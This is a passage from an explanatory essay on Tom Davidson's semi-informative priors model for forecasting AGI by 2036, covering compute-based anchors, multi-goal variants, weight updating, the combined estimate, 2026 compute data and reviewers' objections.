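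- **Brain debugging.** The first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find the faults. Two weeks is about 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10²¹ FLOP. The hypothesis gives AGI no chance below that level.

He doesn't literally believe any of them, and he concedes that they depart from the spirit of a method that is supposed to ignore how anyone might build AGI. He kept them because they gave broadly similar results, which he took as a sign of robustness.

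What he calls the evolutionary anchor combines the hypotheses about evolution and brain debugging. The count of failures begins at 10²¹ FLOP, and AGI has even odds of arriving by 10⁴¹, which is 20 orders of magnitude later. With one virtual success, the number of virtual failures equals the number of trials needed for even odds, so the virtual failures also span 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much computation as brain debugging, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more, so those are the real failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then:

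$100 million: 3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) = 3.3/25.8 ≈ 13%

$100 billion: 6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) = 6.3/28.8 ≈ 22%

The lifetime anchor uses only the hypothesis about lifetime learning and starts counting from the computation that $1 bought in 1956. That starting point is 18.2 orders of magnitude below 10²⁴ FLOP, and AI research had covered 17.7 of them by 2020. The same formula gives 8.5% and 15%, compared with Davidson's 8.9% and 16%.

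The lifetime anchor gives the lower forecasts, although it puts even odds at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given AGI almost a 50% chance of arriving by the time of GPT-3, so the failure to develop it by then greatly lowers the anchor's forecasts. The evolutionary anchor counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP. If it also counted from $1 of computation in 1956, its forecasts would fall to about 6% and 11%. The late start, which more than doubles the forecasts, is based on a guess that AGI needs as much computing power as a brain and two weeks of testing.

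Davidson doesn't combine lifetime learning with brain debugging, and he gives his reasons in the notes to the Open Philanthropy edition. Someone who accepts the lifetime hypothesis will probably think that AGI might run on much less computation than a brain, which contradicts the brain-debugging hypothesis. The two quantities are also only three orders of magnitude apart, so a forecaster who used both would put half of all the probability into that narrow gap and get a forecast of 30% to 50% for 2036. He thinks such rough hypotheses can't justify that much confidence.

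### When there is an upper limit

Fifty percent is a cautious figure for the evolutionary hypothesis. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so someone could reasonably be far more confident that engineers with the same amount of computation would succeed. Davidson chose 50% partly to be conservative and partly because his framework can't sensibly represent much higher confidence.

Because the distribution has a long tail, confidence in an upper limit shifts probability towards the start of the range. If a forecaster is 80% confident that AGI will arrive by 10⁴¹ FLOP, the virtual failures must span 5 orders of magnitude instead of 20, because 20/(5 + 20) is 80%. AGI then has a 50% chance of arriving by 10²⁶ FLOP, and the forecast for 2036 rises to 31% with $100 million of spending and 46% with $100 billion.

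A log-uniform distribution avoids this by giving every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability. Davidson sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI takes more computation than evolution did, and spreads the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Each order of magnitude starts with a 4% chance.
2. By 2020, AI research had covered about 2.5 of them without success. (His note says 2.7, which makes little difference.) The remaining possibilities share the probability that this frees up, so the chance for each order of magnitude rises to about 4.5%.
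3. Another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 give a 15% chance of AGI, and another 6.3 give about 28%. His table has 29%.

Failure to develop AGI has opposite effects in the two models. Under the log-uniform distribution, the chance that the next order of magnitude of computation brings AGI rises from 4% at 10²¹ FLOP to 17% at 10⁴⁰, because less room remains before the limit. This rise makes sense only if one believes in the limit. Under the evolutionary anchor, the chance falls from 4.8% to 2.5%.

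The log-uniform forecast is also more sensitive to where that limit lies. If evolution had used 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, the $100 million forecast would rise from 15% to 22%, while the evolutionary anchor's would rise only from 13% to 17%. Davidson warns that an arbitrary end-point makes the forecast arbitrary too, so he uses the log-uniform distribution nowhere else. He suggests that a log-normal distribution might also suit a forecaster with an upper limit, but he didn't model it.

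### The combined estimate

Davidson gives the four models equal weight:

| Spending on the largest system by 2036 | Research effort (1/300, X = 5) | Lifetime anchor | Evolutionary anchor | Log-uniform | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7.0% | 8.9% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| $100 billion | 13% | 16% | 22% | 29% | 20% |

He also weights the two levels of spending equally, which gives a central estimate of 15%. He keeps the range of 2% to 25% from the calibration against research effort. The low end uses a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/1000, an X of 10 and $100 million of spending. The high end uses a probability of 1/100, an X of 1 and $100 billion of spending.

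The central estimate is almost four times the 4% from calendar years, and the biological hypotheses account for a good part of the difference. Without them, it would be about 10%. Three of the four models depend on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent models would be. Two of the four start counting at 10²¹ FLOP, which puts half the weight on a late start. Davidson defends that share by saying he finds the brain-debugging hypothesis plausible if computation is an important driver of progress. He gives late starts much less weight when he counts years or researchers.

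The number of virtual successes matters more when counting computation than when counting calendar years, because there are more failures to learn from. If every model starts in 1956, halving the virtual successes lowers the central estimate from 12% to 9.2% and the high end from 22% to 13%. If late starts get half the weight, the same change lowers the central estimate only from 15% to 14%. Davidson eventually lowers his computation figures to 13% for the central estimate and 22% for the high end, although his report's summary still gives 15% as the central estimate.

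### How the forecasts of computation have fared

The conservative case was meant to describe the largest system of 2036, but AI developers had almost reached it by 2025. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and the conservative case allowed for an increase of 3.3 over sixteen years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already achieved more than half of that increase, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

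The aggressive case corresponds to 1,300 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the aggressive level in about four and a half years. Even if the computation used in the largest training run only doubled each year from late 2026, it would reach that level around the end of 2036.

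Fivefold growth may not continue. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely. Growth could therefore slow after 2027 unless developers compensate by using more chips. The aggressive case is also demanding by the standard of today's facilities. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, the whole site would take about four weeks to match the conservative case and more than 70 years to match the aggressive one.

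Davidson's price forecast is harder to check, because developers seldom publish what a model cost. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cost was $30 million, a dollar bought about 18 times as much computation as it had for GPT-3. Davidson assumed that prices would fall a hundredfold over sixteen years, which implies only a threefold fall in the first four. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI inferred the computation from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Still, computation has probably become cheaper faster than he expected. If so, $100 billion in 2036 will buy more than 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

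Recent AI development also casts some doubt on the idea that only the largest system counts. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that OpenAI used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is only part of the computation behind a system. But unless the later stages made up the difference, GPT-5 added no trials. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in the same article, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. If developers are now making progress by means other than size, the count of trials leaves out some of that progress.

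The definition also leaves out how many groups are working at the frontier. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI projects from current trends that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Only those that set a new record would be trials, while Davidson's preferred measure, the total computation used in AI research, would include the computation for all of them.

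### What the model gives now

The growth in computation since 2020 affects the forecast for 2036 in two ways. Developers have increased computation by another 3.2 orders of magnitude without producing AGI, so those trials now count as failures. The fast growth also makes the aggressive case more plausible than it was in 2020, so more trials may still come.

On the evolutionary anchor, the failures now run from 10²¹ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.7 orders of magnitude. If the largest system reaches the aggressive level by 2036, the chance of AGI is:

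3.1 / (20 + 5.7 + 3.1) = 3.1/28.8 ≈ 11%

In 2020 the same calculation gave 22%. The forecast has halved mainly because developers have used up half of the opportunities, and only slightly because their failure shows that AGI is hard. As of 2020, the increase in computation from GPT-3 to Grok 4 had about a 12.5% chance of producing AGI. Because failure was much more likely than success, it lowers the chance for each further order of magnitude only from about 4.4% to 3.9%.

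The table repeats the calculation for all four models, starting from Grok 4 and assuming nobody has built AGI yet. It includes $1 billion of spending, the level Davidson uses in his final central estimate.

| Largest system by 2036 | Research effort (1/300, X = 5) | Lifetime anchor | Evolutionary anchor | Log-uniform | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($100 million) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
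| 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP ($1 billion) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP ($100 billion) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 11% | 16% | 10% |

The conservative case is no longer very informative, since it would mean that the largest system hardly grows for a decade. Computation would reach the level in the $1 billion case in less than two years at the recent rate of growth. The forecast now depends on how far computation will grow beyond that level, and Davidson's method needs a separate estimate of this growth.

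The evolutionary anchor could return to its original 22% only if the largest training run kept growing fivefold every year until the end of 2036, when it would use nearly 10³⁴ FLOP. At the price Davidson forecast, that run would cost about a thousand trillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Prices could fall faster than he expected, but each further tenfold increase in computation beyond the aggressive case adds only about three percentage points.

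The count of failures may be out of date. Grok 4 used only about 9% more computation than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, so the public record contains fewer than ten new trials since February 2025. Fivefold annual growth would have produced more than 200 trials by September 2026. Either growth at the frontier has slowed sharply or developers have trained larger systems without disclosing their size. If someone has already reached 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, the chance of AGI by the time computation reaches the aggressive level falls from 11% to about 9%.

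## Changing the model and combining the estimates

Davidson doesn't believe that every trial has the same chance of producing AGI. He keeps the assumption because he thinks more realistic models give similar forecasts for 2036, and he tests that claim before combining his estimates into the figure of 8%.

### AGI as several goals

Programs that can do virtually any cognitive task would have to be able to drive, teach and give business advice. Building them may also require separate breakthroughs in areas such as planning, memory and learning from few examples. Davidson's conjunctive model treats such requirements as independent goals. Each goal has its own unknown chance of success per year, and success at one gives no information about how hard the others are. AGI arrives when researchers have achieved all the goals, in any order.

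The chance of achieving one goal within m years is m/(N + m − 1), as before. For k goals with the same inputs, the chance of achieving them all is:

[m / (N + m − 1)]^k

Adding goals without changing the first-trial probability would make AGI less likely. But Davidson thinks his first-trial probability of 1/300 already allows for AGI having many parts, because the historical projects he compared it with also had many parts. He therefore raises the first-trial probability of each goal until the chance of AGI in the first 100 years is back at 25%. This makes it about 1/100 per goal with two goals, and about 1/17 with ten.

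In this table, the third and fourth columns give probabilities as calculated from 1956:

| Number of goals | First-trial probability of each | AGI by 2020 | AGI between 2021 and 2036 | AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 15.4% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | about 1/2.4 | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.9% |

The forecast rises because early success becomes much less likely. With two goals, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 300. The total for the century stays the same, so the chance in later years must be higher. Davidson finds that the yearly chance in the conjunctive models overtakes that in the original model after 25 to 50 years, even with 1,000 goals, and AI research had passed that point by 2020.

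The forecast also stays fairly high because the model contains no information about how many goals remain. The absence of AGI in 2020 shows only that at least one goal is unfinished. With two goals, there is a 56% chance that one remains and a 44% chance that both do. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 8.9% if one remains and 0.8% if both remain:

56% × 8.9% + 44% × 0.8% ≈ 5.4%

With 100 goals, the model implies that only 2.4 remain on average. This is optimistic because the model is calibrated to give a 25% chance of achieving all 100 goals within a century, which requires almost a 99% chance of achieving any particular one. Each goal then has a 42% chance of being achieved in its first year, close to the 50% that made Laplace's rule absurd for AGI. The 6.9% is therefore more useful as a test of how far the forecast can move than as a more realistic estimate.

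The increase is similar for other first-trial probabilities. Going from one goal to 100 raises the forecast from 12% to 15% if the original probability is 1/50, and from 1.5% to 2.9% if it is 1/1000. Davidson concludes that allowing for several goals should multiply the forecast by between 1 and 2. None of the rules in his final calculation includes this adjustment.

### Knowing that goals remain

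The forecast changes completely if someone knows that several independent goals remain. Davidson gives an example with three goals that researchers have pursued without success since 1956. Even with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, each has only a 16/81 chance of success by 2036, and the chance of achieving all three is:

(16/81)³ ≈ 0.8%

The chance is 4% with two goals remaining and 0.03% with five. It is higher over a longer period, and even with three goals remaining there is a 22% chance of AGI by 2120.

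The low figure depends on the goals being independent. Suppose AGI had originally required 1,000 goals and researchers had achieved 997 of them. Most people would take that as a sign that the last three were achievable, but in this model the 997 successes don't raise the forecast. If the three goals were so closely related that researchers would achieve them all at once, the forecast would be 20%, as for a single goal. With three goals remaining, the forecast could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to 20%, depending on how related they are.

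Davidson suggests that a more plausible way to get a low forecast would be to assume that researchers have pursued the remaining goals for only about five years. He didn't model this, and a shorter record of failure would raise the forecast. With Laplace's rule, three goals and five years of failure give (16/22)³, or 38%. A low forecast would require a low first-trial probability for each goal.

The forecaster in isolation can't use any of this, because counting the remaining goals requires knowing what AI systems can already do. But they can still get a very low figure by calibrating the model over a longer period. For example, a model with 100 goals can be set to give a 33% chance of AGI within 500 years, the same as a single goal with a first-trial probability of 1/1000. The chance within the first 100 years is then only about 0.5%, and the forecast for 2036 is about 0.1%, compared with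 1.5% for the single goal. Davidson thinks it is unreasonable to be confident in such a view but reasonable to give it some weight, which he does by raising the weight he puts on AGI being impossible.

### Steps in a fixed order

Some achievements may depend on earlier ones. In Davidson's sequential model, researchers must complete a series of steps in order and can complete at most one per trial. The difficulty of each step is again independent of the others. He found no convenient formula for this model, so he ran simulations, still holding the chance of AGI in the first 100 years fixed.

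The results resemble those of the conjunctive model, but the chance of AGI stays low for longer and then rises more. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the original model after about 50 years. From then on, the two models' estimates are within roughly a factor of two of each other. As before, the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left, and there may be only one.

With enough steps, the chance could stay low well beyond 2020, which would make the forecast for 2036 very low. Davidson rejects such models because the need for many steps could not reasonably have made anyone in 1956 sure that AGI would take more than 64 years. That seems right for someone as uncertain as his isolated forecaster. But the agreement between the models then depends partly on a judgement about which of them to allow.

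### Would another distribution give a different answer?

Appendix 12 of Davidson's report gives a more general defence. It treats the beta-geometric distribution as a direct statement of how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, rather than as the result of repeated trials. Someone could accept that statement without believing that AI research consists of independent attempts. The remaining question is whether a curve of a different shape would give a different forecast.

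Davidson expects the difference to be less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure, and how fast the inputs will grow. His argument goes through the parts of the curve:

- The first-trial probability sets its starting height, which can be anything.
- Fewer virtual successes make it fall faster at first, with no limit on how fast.
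- With v virtual successes, the probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/n^(1 + v), so the forecaster can also choose how thick the tail is.

The curve can't rise or stay flat. Davidson handles rising curves by using several goals, or by counting trials by research effort or computation so that more of them occur in later years. To show that a flat curve would make little difference, he compares three forecasts for a first-trial probability of 1/300: 4.2% from his usual model, 5.2% from a forecaster who knows p for certain, and 5.3% from a flat curve.

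The comparison contains an error. The 5.3% is 16/300, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 calculated from 1956, while the other two figures are conditional on AGI not having been developed by 2020. Since a flat curve gives a 64/300 chance of AGI by 2020, the correct figure is 16/236, or 6.8%. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, the correction raises the flat forecast from 16% to 44%, five times the 8.9% from Davidson's model.

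So the shape of the curve can matter a great deal if the models agree only about the first year. But a flat 1% a year makes AGI certain by 2056, which nobody deeply uncertain about its difficulty should accept. It is fairer to require the curves to agree about the first 100 years, as Davidson does with the conjunctive model. The following forecasts all start from a 25% chance of AGI in that period:

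| Shape of the curve | Chance of AGI by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|
| Davidson's model with one virtual success | 4.2% |
| Constant yearly chance, unaffected by failure | 4.5% |
| Log-normal distribution with a median of 300 years | 4.5% |
| Equal probability for each of the first 100 years | 4.8% |
| Two goals | 5.4% |
| Probability rising steadily over the first 100 years | 6.4% |
| 100 goals | 6.9% |

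On this test, Davidson's claim holds because the highest figure is 1.6 times the lowest. It would fail for a curve with a sharp peak. If the whole 25% fell between 2021 and 2036, for example, the forecast would be 25%. Davidson excludes such curves because the isolated forecaster has no reason to single out those years. The claim also fails for models that agree only about the first 500 years, as the forecast of 0.1% shows.

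Davidson describes his argument as somewhat convincing but not watertight, and lists other possible distributions. Two of them already belong to his family of distributions. The Lomax distribution is its continuous version, and the Yule–Simon distribution is the case with one virtual failure. The argument does establish that the 4.2% depends much less on the exact curve than on the 25% chance for the first century. That 25% is equivalent to the first-trial probability of 1/300, so choosing a more elaborate distribution wouldn't avoid the need to judge how hard AGI is.

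### Updating the weights

A forecaster who can't decide between several update rules can give each one a weight and average their forecasts. The weights should then change as years pass without AGI, because a rule that gave AGI a high chance by 2020 has predicted worse than one that gave it a low chance. Davidson calls weights that change this way a hyperprior.

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, counting calendar years. The update takes three steps:

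1. Find the chance that each rule gave to there being no AGI by 2020. This is 99/163, or 0.61, for 1/100, and 999/1063, or 0.94, for 1/1000.
2. Multiply each chance by the initial weight of 0.5, which gives 0.30 and 0.47.
3. Divide each result by their total, 0.77. The new weights are 39% and 61%.

The forecast for 2036 is then:

39% × 8.9% + 61% × 1.5% ≈ 4.4%

With the original weights, the forecast would have been 5.2%. The difference is small because neither rule made AGI by 2020 very likely. Updating matters more if the forecaster also includes a first-trial probability of 1/10 and starts with equal weight on all three. The weight on 1/10 then falls from a third to 7%, and the forecast drops from 9.5% to 5.4%.

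Davidson at first thought this updating was optional, and even that fixed weights might be better, but he changed his mind because they lead to contradictions. In his example, Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that each press has a 50% chance of making one. The chance of a sound on the first press is therefore 25%. If Alex never changes the weights, it stays at 25% for every later press, even if all the earlier ones were silent. The chance of at least one sound in three presses is then 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But Alex also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, which means the chance of hearing one can't be above 50%. Someone could offer Alex a set of bets, each fair by Alex's own probabilities, that together would lose Alex money whatever happened.

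Rules that count different things are updated in the same way. Davidson pairs the calendar-year rule with a computation rule that sets X at 1, so a doubling of computation counts as much as a doubling of research. The computation rule gave AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2020, so its weight falls from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast for 2036 falls from 13% to 8.3%. Rules with a late start date mostly avoid this loss of weight. The evolutionary anchor, for example, gains weight when paired with the calendar-year rule, because it gave AGI a smaller chance of arriving by 2020 than the calendar-year rule did.

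Averaging over several first-trial probabilities also makes the forecast respond more to failure. With 0.5 virtual successes, 100 failures reduce a yearly chance of 1/300 to 1/500. If the forecaster instead starts with equal weights on 1/200 and 1/600, which also average 1/300, the same failures reduce it to 1/550. Davidson says that raising the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 0.65 would cancel the difference, so he doesn't consider it important.

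### The chance that AGI is impossible

All the update rules imply that AGI will arrive if the trials continue without limit. To allow for the possibility that it never will, Davidson adds a rule that gives every trial a zero chance of success. Failure is certain under this rule, so each failed trial increases the rule's weight.

Suppose it starts with a weight of 20%, and the remaining 80% goes to calendar-year trials with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The second rule gave a 0.82 chance to there being no AGI by 2020. The weight on impossibility therefore becomes:

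0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.82) ≈ 23%

The remaining 77% applies to a forecast of 4.2%, so the combined forecast is 3.2%.

For higher first-trial probabilities, the effect is larger:

| First-trial probability | Forecast without impossibility | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | Forecast with impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
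| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |

Beyond a certain point, greater initial optimism lowers the forecast. Someone who thought AGI would be easy should find 64 years of failure so surprising that impossibility becomes the most likely explanation. With these inputs, no first-trial probability gives a forecast above about 8.2%, whereas the ceiling is 20% when AGI is certain to be possible. Davidson finds it implausible that a few decades of failure should make anyone so pessimistic. He takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100.

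For anyone who chose the first-trial probability to match a 25% chance of AGI in the first century, the table may exaggerate the effect of putting 20% of the weight on impossibility. Keeping that 25% requires raising the other rule's first-trial probability to about 1/220, which gives a forecast of 4.0%, barely below the original 4.2%. The larger drop to 3.2% is right only for someone who hadn't already allowed for impossibility when choosing the 25%.

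### Assembling the estimate

Davidson builds low, central and high estimates from the update rules he has considered:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on rules with a late start date | 0% | 15% | 70% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
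| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Spending on the largest system by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

(His summary puts the high estimate's late-start weight at 80%, apparently counting the 10% on impossibility. His detailed inputs also list 11% growth in research effort for that estimate, but it takes 16% to reproduce the 18%.)

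The forecasts for 2100 assume that research effort grows more slowly after 2036, that spending on the largest system stays constant from then on, and that the price of computation halves every two and a half years.

Davidson sets all four rows of initial weights by intuition. Counting research effort and computation uses more of the isolated forecaster's information than counting years, but requires more speculative reasoning. He finds these considerations about equally persuasive, so he gives the three kinds of trial equal weight in the central estimate. Joe Halpern, a reviewer, objected to merging probabilities this way.

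Davidson also chose the weights within computation by intuition. In the central estimate, the 30% weight on computation consists of 5% for the rule based on research effort, 10% for the lifetime anchor and 15% for the evolutionary anchor. The log-uniform distribution, which had a quarter of the weight in his earlier average for computation, now has none.

The next table works through the central estimate. The last column is each rule's revised weight multiplied by its forecast.

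| Rule | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Revised weight | Forecast for 2036 | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 0.82 | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Research effort | 30% | 0.65 | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Computation, based on research effort | 5% | 0.61 | 4% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| Computation, lifetime anchor | 10% | 0.51 | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Computation, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 0.89 | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
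| AGI is impossible | 10% | 1 | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7.3%, which matches a figure in the notes to Open Philanthropy's 2021 edition. The main text has 7.5% in one table and 8% elsewhere, although 7.3% would normally round to 7%. These differences are far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

The evolutionary anchor starts with 15% of the weight but contributes more to the result than any other rule. It has the highest forecast, and it keeps more of its weight when the weights change because it starts counting failures later. If it counted failures from 1956, like the other rules, the central estimate would fall by about a fifth, from 7.3% to about 5.8%.

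Davidson considers the low and high estimates reasonable bounds, but fairly extreme, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one several optimistic choices. The method doesn't give a probability that the true answer lies between them. The low estimate is low because it uses a low first-trial probability and gives computation no weight. The failure to develop AGI by 2020 reduces it very little, since its rules gave that outcome at least a 90% chance.

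### Which inputs matter most

Davidson regards the first-trial probability as the most important input, followed by the definition of a trial, late start dates, and the forecasts of research effort and computation. Changing one input at a time in the central calculation gives a slightly different order:

| Input changed | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a trial | Calendar years only; computation only | 3.7% to 12% |
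| First-trial probability for calendar years | 1/1000; 1/100 | 4.7% to 10% |
| Start date | 1956 for every rule; 2000 for calendar years and research effort | 5.8% to 8.1% |
| Spending on the largest system | $100 million; $100 billion | 6.5% to 8.8% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20%; 0% | 6.3% to 8.4% |
| Growth in research effort | 7%; 16% | 6.8% to 7.7% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5; 1 | 6.6% to 7.3% |

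(Davidson reports 7.4% for the start date of 2000, but that matches a change to the calendar-year rule alone.)

The definition of a trial comes first here because the two biological anchors don't use the calendar-year probability, so changing that probability leaves a quarter of the initial weight unaffected. Within the calendar-year rule, the first-trial probability matters much more, and increasing it from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast sixfold. Epoch AI concludes that the extensions to several goals, changing weights and impossibility mostly have little effect on the final numbers. That is true of the central estimate, although impossibility affects it more than the number of virtual successes does.

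## What the reviewers and other critics contested

The most fundamental objection from the academics who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy was to Davidson's last step, which merges six update rules into one probability. The reviewers were Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell; Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University; and the philosophers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

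Halpern read a draft that gave a central estimate of about 7% and a range of 1% to 17%. He called the draft the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, and he thought 7% was probably as reasonable as any other figure for someone who wants a single number. But he wouldn't bet money on it, and he doubted that people should want a single number.

### Whether one probability is enough

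Halpern objects that a single probability doesn't show how sure we are of it. We give a 1/2 chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin whose bias is completely unknown, since we have no reason to favour either side of the second coin. But we are far surer of that number for the fair coin.

Davidson's model does treat a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias differently once the tosses begin. After ten tails, the chance of heads is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule puts it at 1/12 for the other. Before the first toss, however, the chance is 1/2 for both, so someone who has to bet then can't use the difference. People deciding now how to prepare for AGI are in much the same position.

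Combining update rules also hides how widely their forecasts vary. Davidson's 7.3% averages forecasts ranging from zero, if AGI is impossible, to 16% for the evolutionary anchor. Six rules that all gave 7.3% would produce the same average. Halpern would keep the rules separate, give each a weight, revise the weights as evidence comes in, and pass the whole set to decision-makers. He would also include distributions from outside Davidson's family.

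Davidson agrees that merging the rules is a substantive choice. It does no harm if the decision-maker maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average payoff), since that calculation merges the rules anyway, but other ways of deciding need them kept apart. He says he wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Comparing ways of deciding would have meant listing possible actions and estimating how well each would turn out for different AGI dates. That seems a fair reason to leave the comparison out, and his tables contain most of what someone would need to keep the rules separate.

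Davidson has less of an answer to Halpern's complaint that he never says how confident he is in his ranges. Halpern asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on them. Fair odds against AGI by 2036 are 99 to 1 at a probability of 1%, 11.5 to 1 at 8%, and less than 5 to 1 at 18%. Davidson considers both ends of the range reasonable, so a bettor would learn little from it about which odds to accept.

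### Choosing by regret

Halpern prefers to minimise weighted expected regret, a decision rule from a 2015 paper he wrote with Samantha Leung. Regret is the difference between the payoff of the chosen action and the payoff of the best available action. For each view about the world, the decision-maker calculates an action's expected regret and multiplies it by the weight on that view. The action's score is the largest result across all views, and the decision-maker chooses the action with the lowest score. As the decision-maker becomes certain of one view, the rule's recommendations converge to those of expected utility maximisation.

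Davidson's reply tries the rule on a choice about funding AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

The decision-maker gives equal weight to five views. Four hold that AGI is far away and one that it is near. The expected utilities are:

Invest: (3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6

Don't invest: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1

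Expected utility therefore recommends not investing. For the regret rule, the weights are equal and can be left out. Investing has a regret of 1 if AGI is far away (1 − 0) and none if it is near. Not investing has a regret of 2 if AGI is near (3 − 1) and none if it is far away. The largest possible regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so the regret rule recommends investing.

Davidson concludes that the regret rule may favour preparing for AGI more often, because it guards against the worst case even when that case is unlikely on most views. He thinks this is worth further work.

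His example also shows a problem with the rule, because its recommendation can depend on how the views are divided. If the four views that AGI is far away are combined into one view with four times the weight, the scores become 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for investing and 1/5 × 2 = 0.4 for not investing. The regret rule then recommends not investing, while expected utility gives the same answer as before. Halpern says he doesn't think of his weights as a hyperprior, so he might refuse to add them up. But then he needs another way to decide how much weight to give a view when several people hold it, or when someone splits it into variants.

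Expected utility and the regret rule also give much closer results with Davidson's actual estimate than in the example. His six update rules all give a probability of at most 16% for AGI by 2036. With his revised weights and the other payoffs unchanged, investing becomes the better choice once its payoff in the "near" case exceeds about 14 under expected utility, or about 12 under the regret rule. A reader who thinks preparing for AGI is worth 50 times as much as doing nothing, or only three times as much, would get the same advice from both rules. Halpern's objection matters most to people who take seriously a view that AGI is very likely soon, and Davidson's method deliberately excludes the evidence that might support such a view.

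### Unknown factors and scattered assumptions

Halpern couldn't name an obvious consideration that Davidson had missed, but he was willing to bet that some existed. He suspected that Davidson had thought of more factors the longer he worked, and that ten clever people would think of others. For example, a government hostile to AI research might take power, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Either event would change the chance of success per trial, which the model holds fixed.

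Davidson accepts this and says readers should treat his results as one perspective on the question. The calendar-year estimate is less exposed to the problem than Halpern suggests, because the projects behind the 1/300 figure also went through wars, hostile governments and funding crises. Surprises also don't always cause delay, as the wartime race to build the atom bomb shows. The estimates based on research effort and computation are more exposed because they depend on specific forecasts of growth up to 2036.

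Halpern's other worry about change over time is harder to dismiss. He says that if AGI requires three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one, which Davidson's models with several goals don't do. In the model with two goals, learning how many remained would move the forecast from 5.4% to either 8.9% or 0.8%. Halpern is right that this matters more than the number of goals, which he treated as a minor issue. But a forecaster who followed his advice would have to judge what counts as a breakthrough and how many remain, and Davidson designed the method to avoid those judgements.

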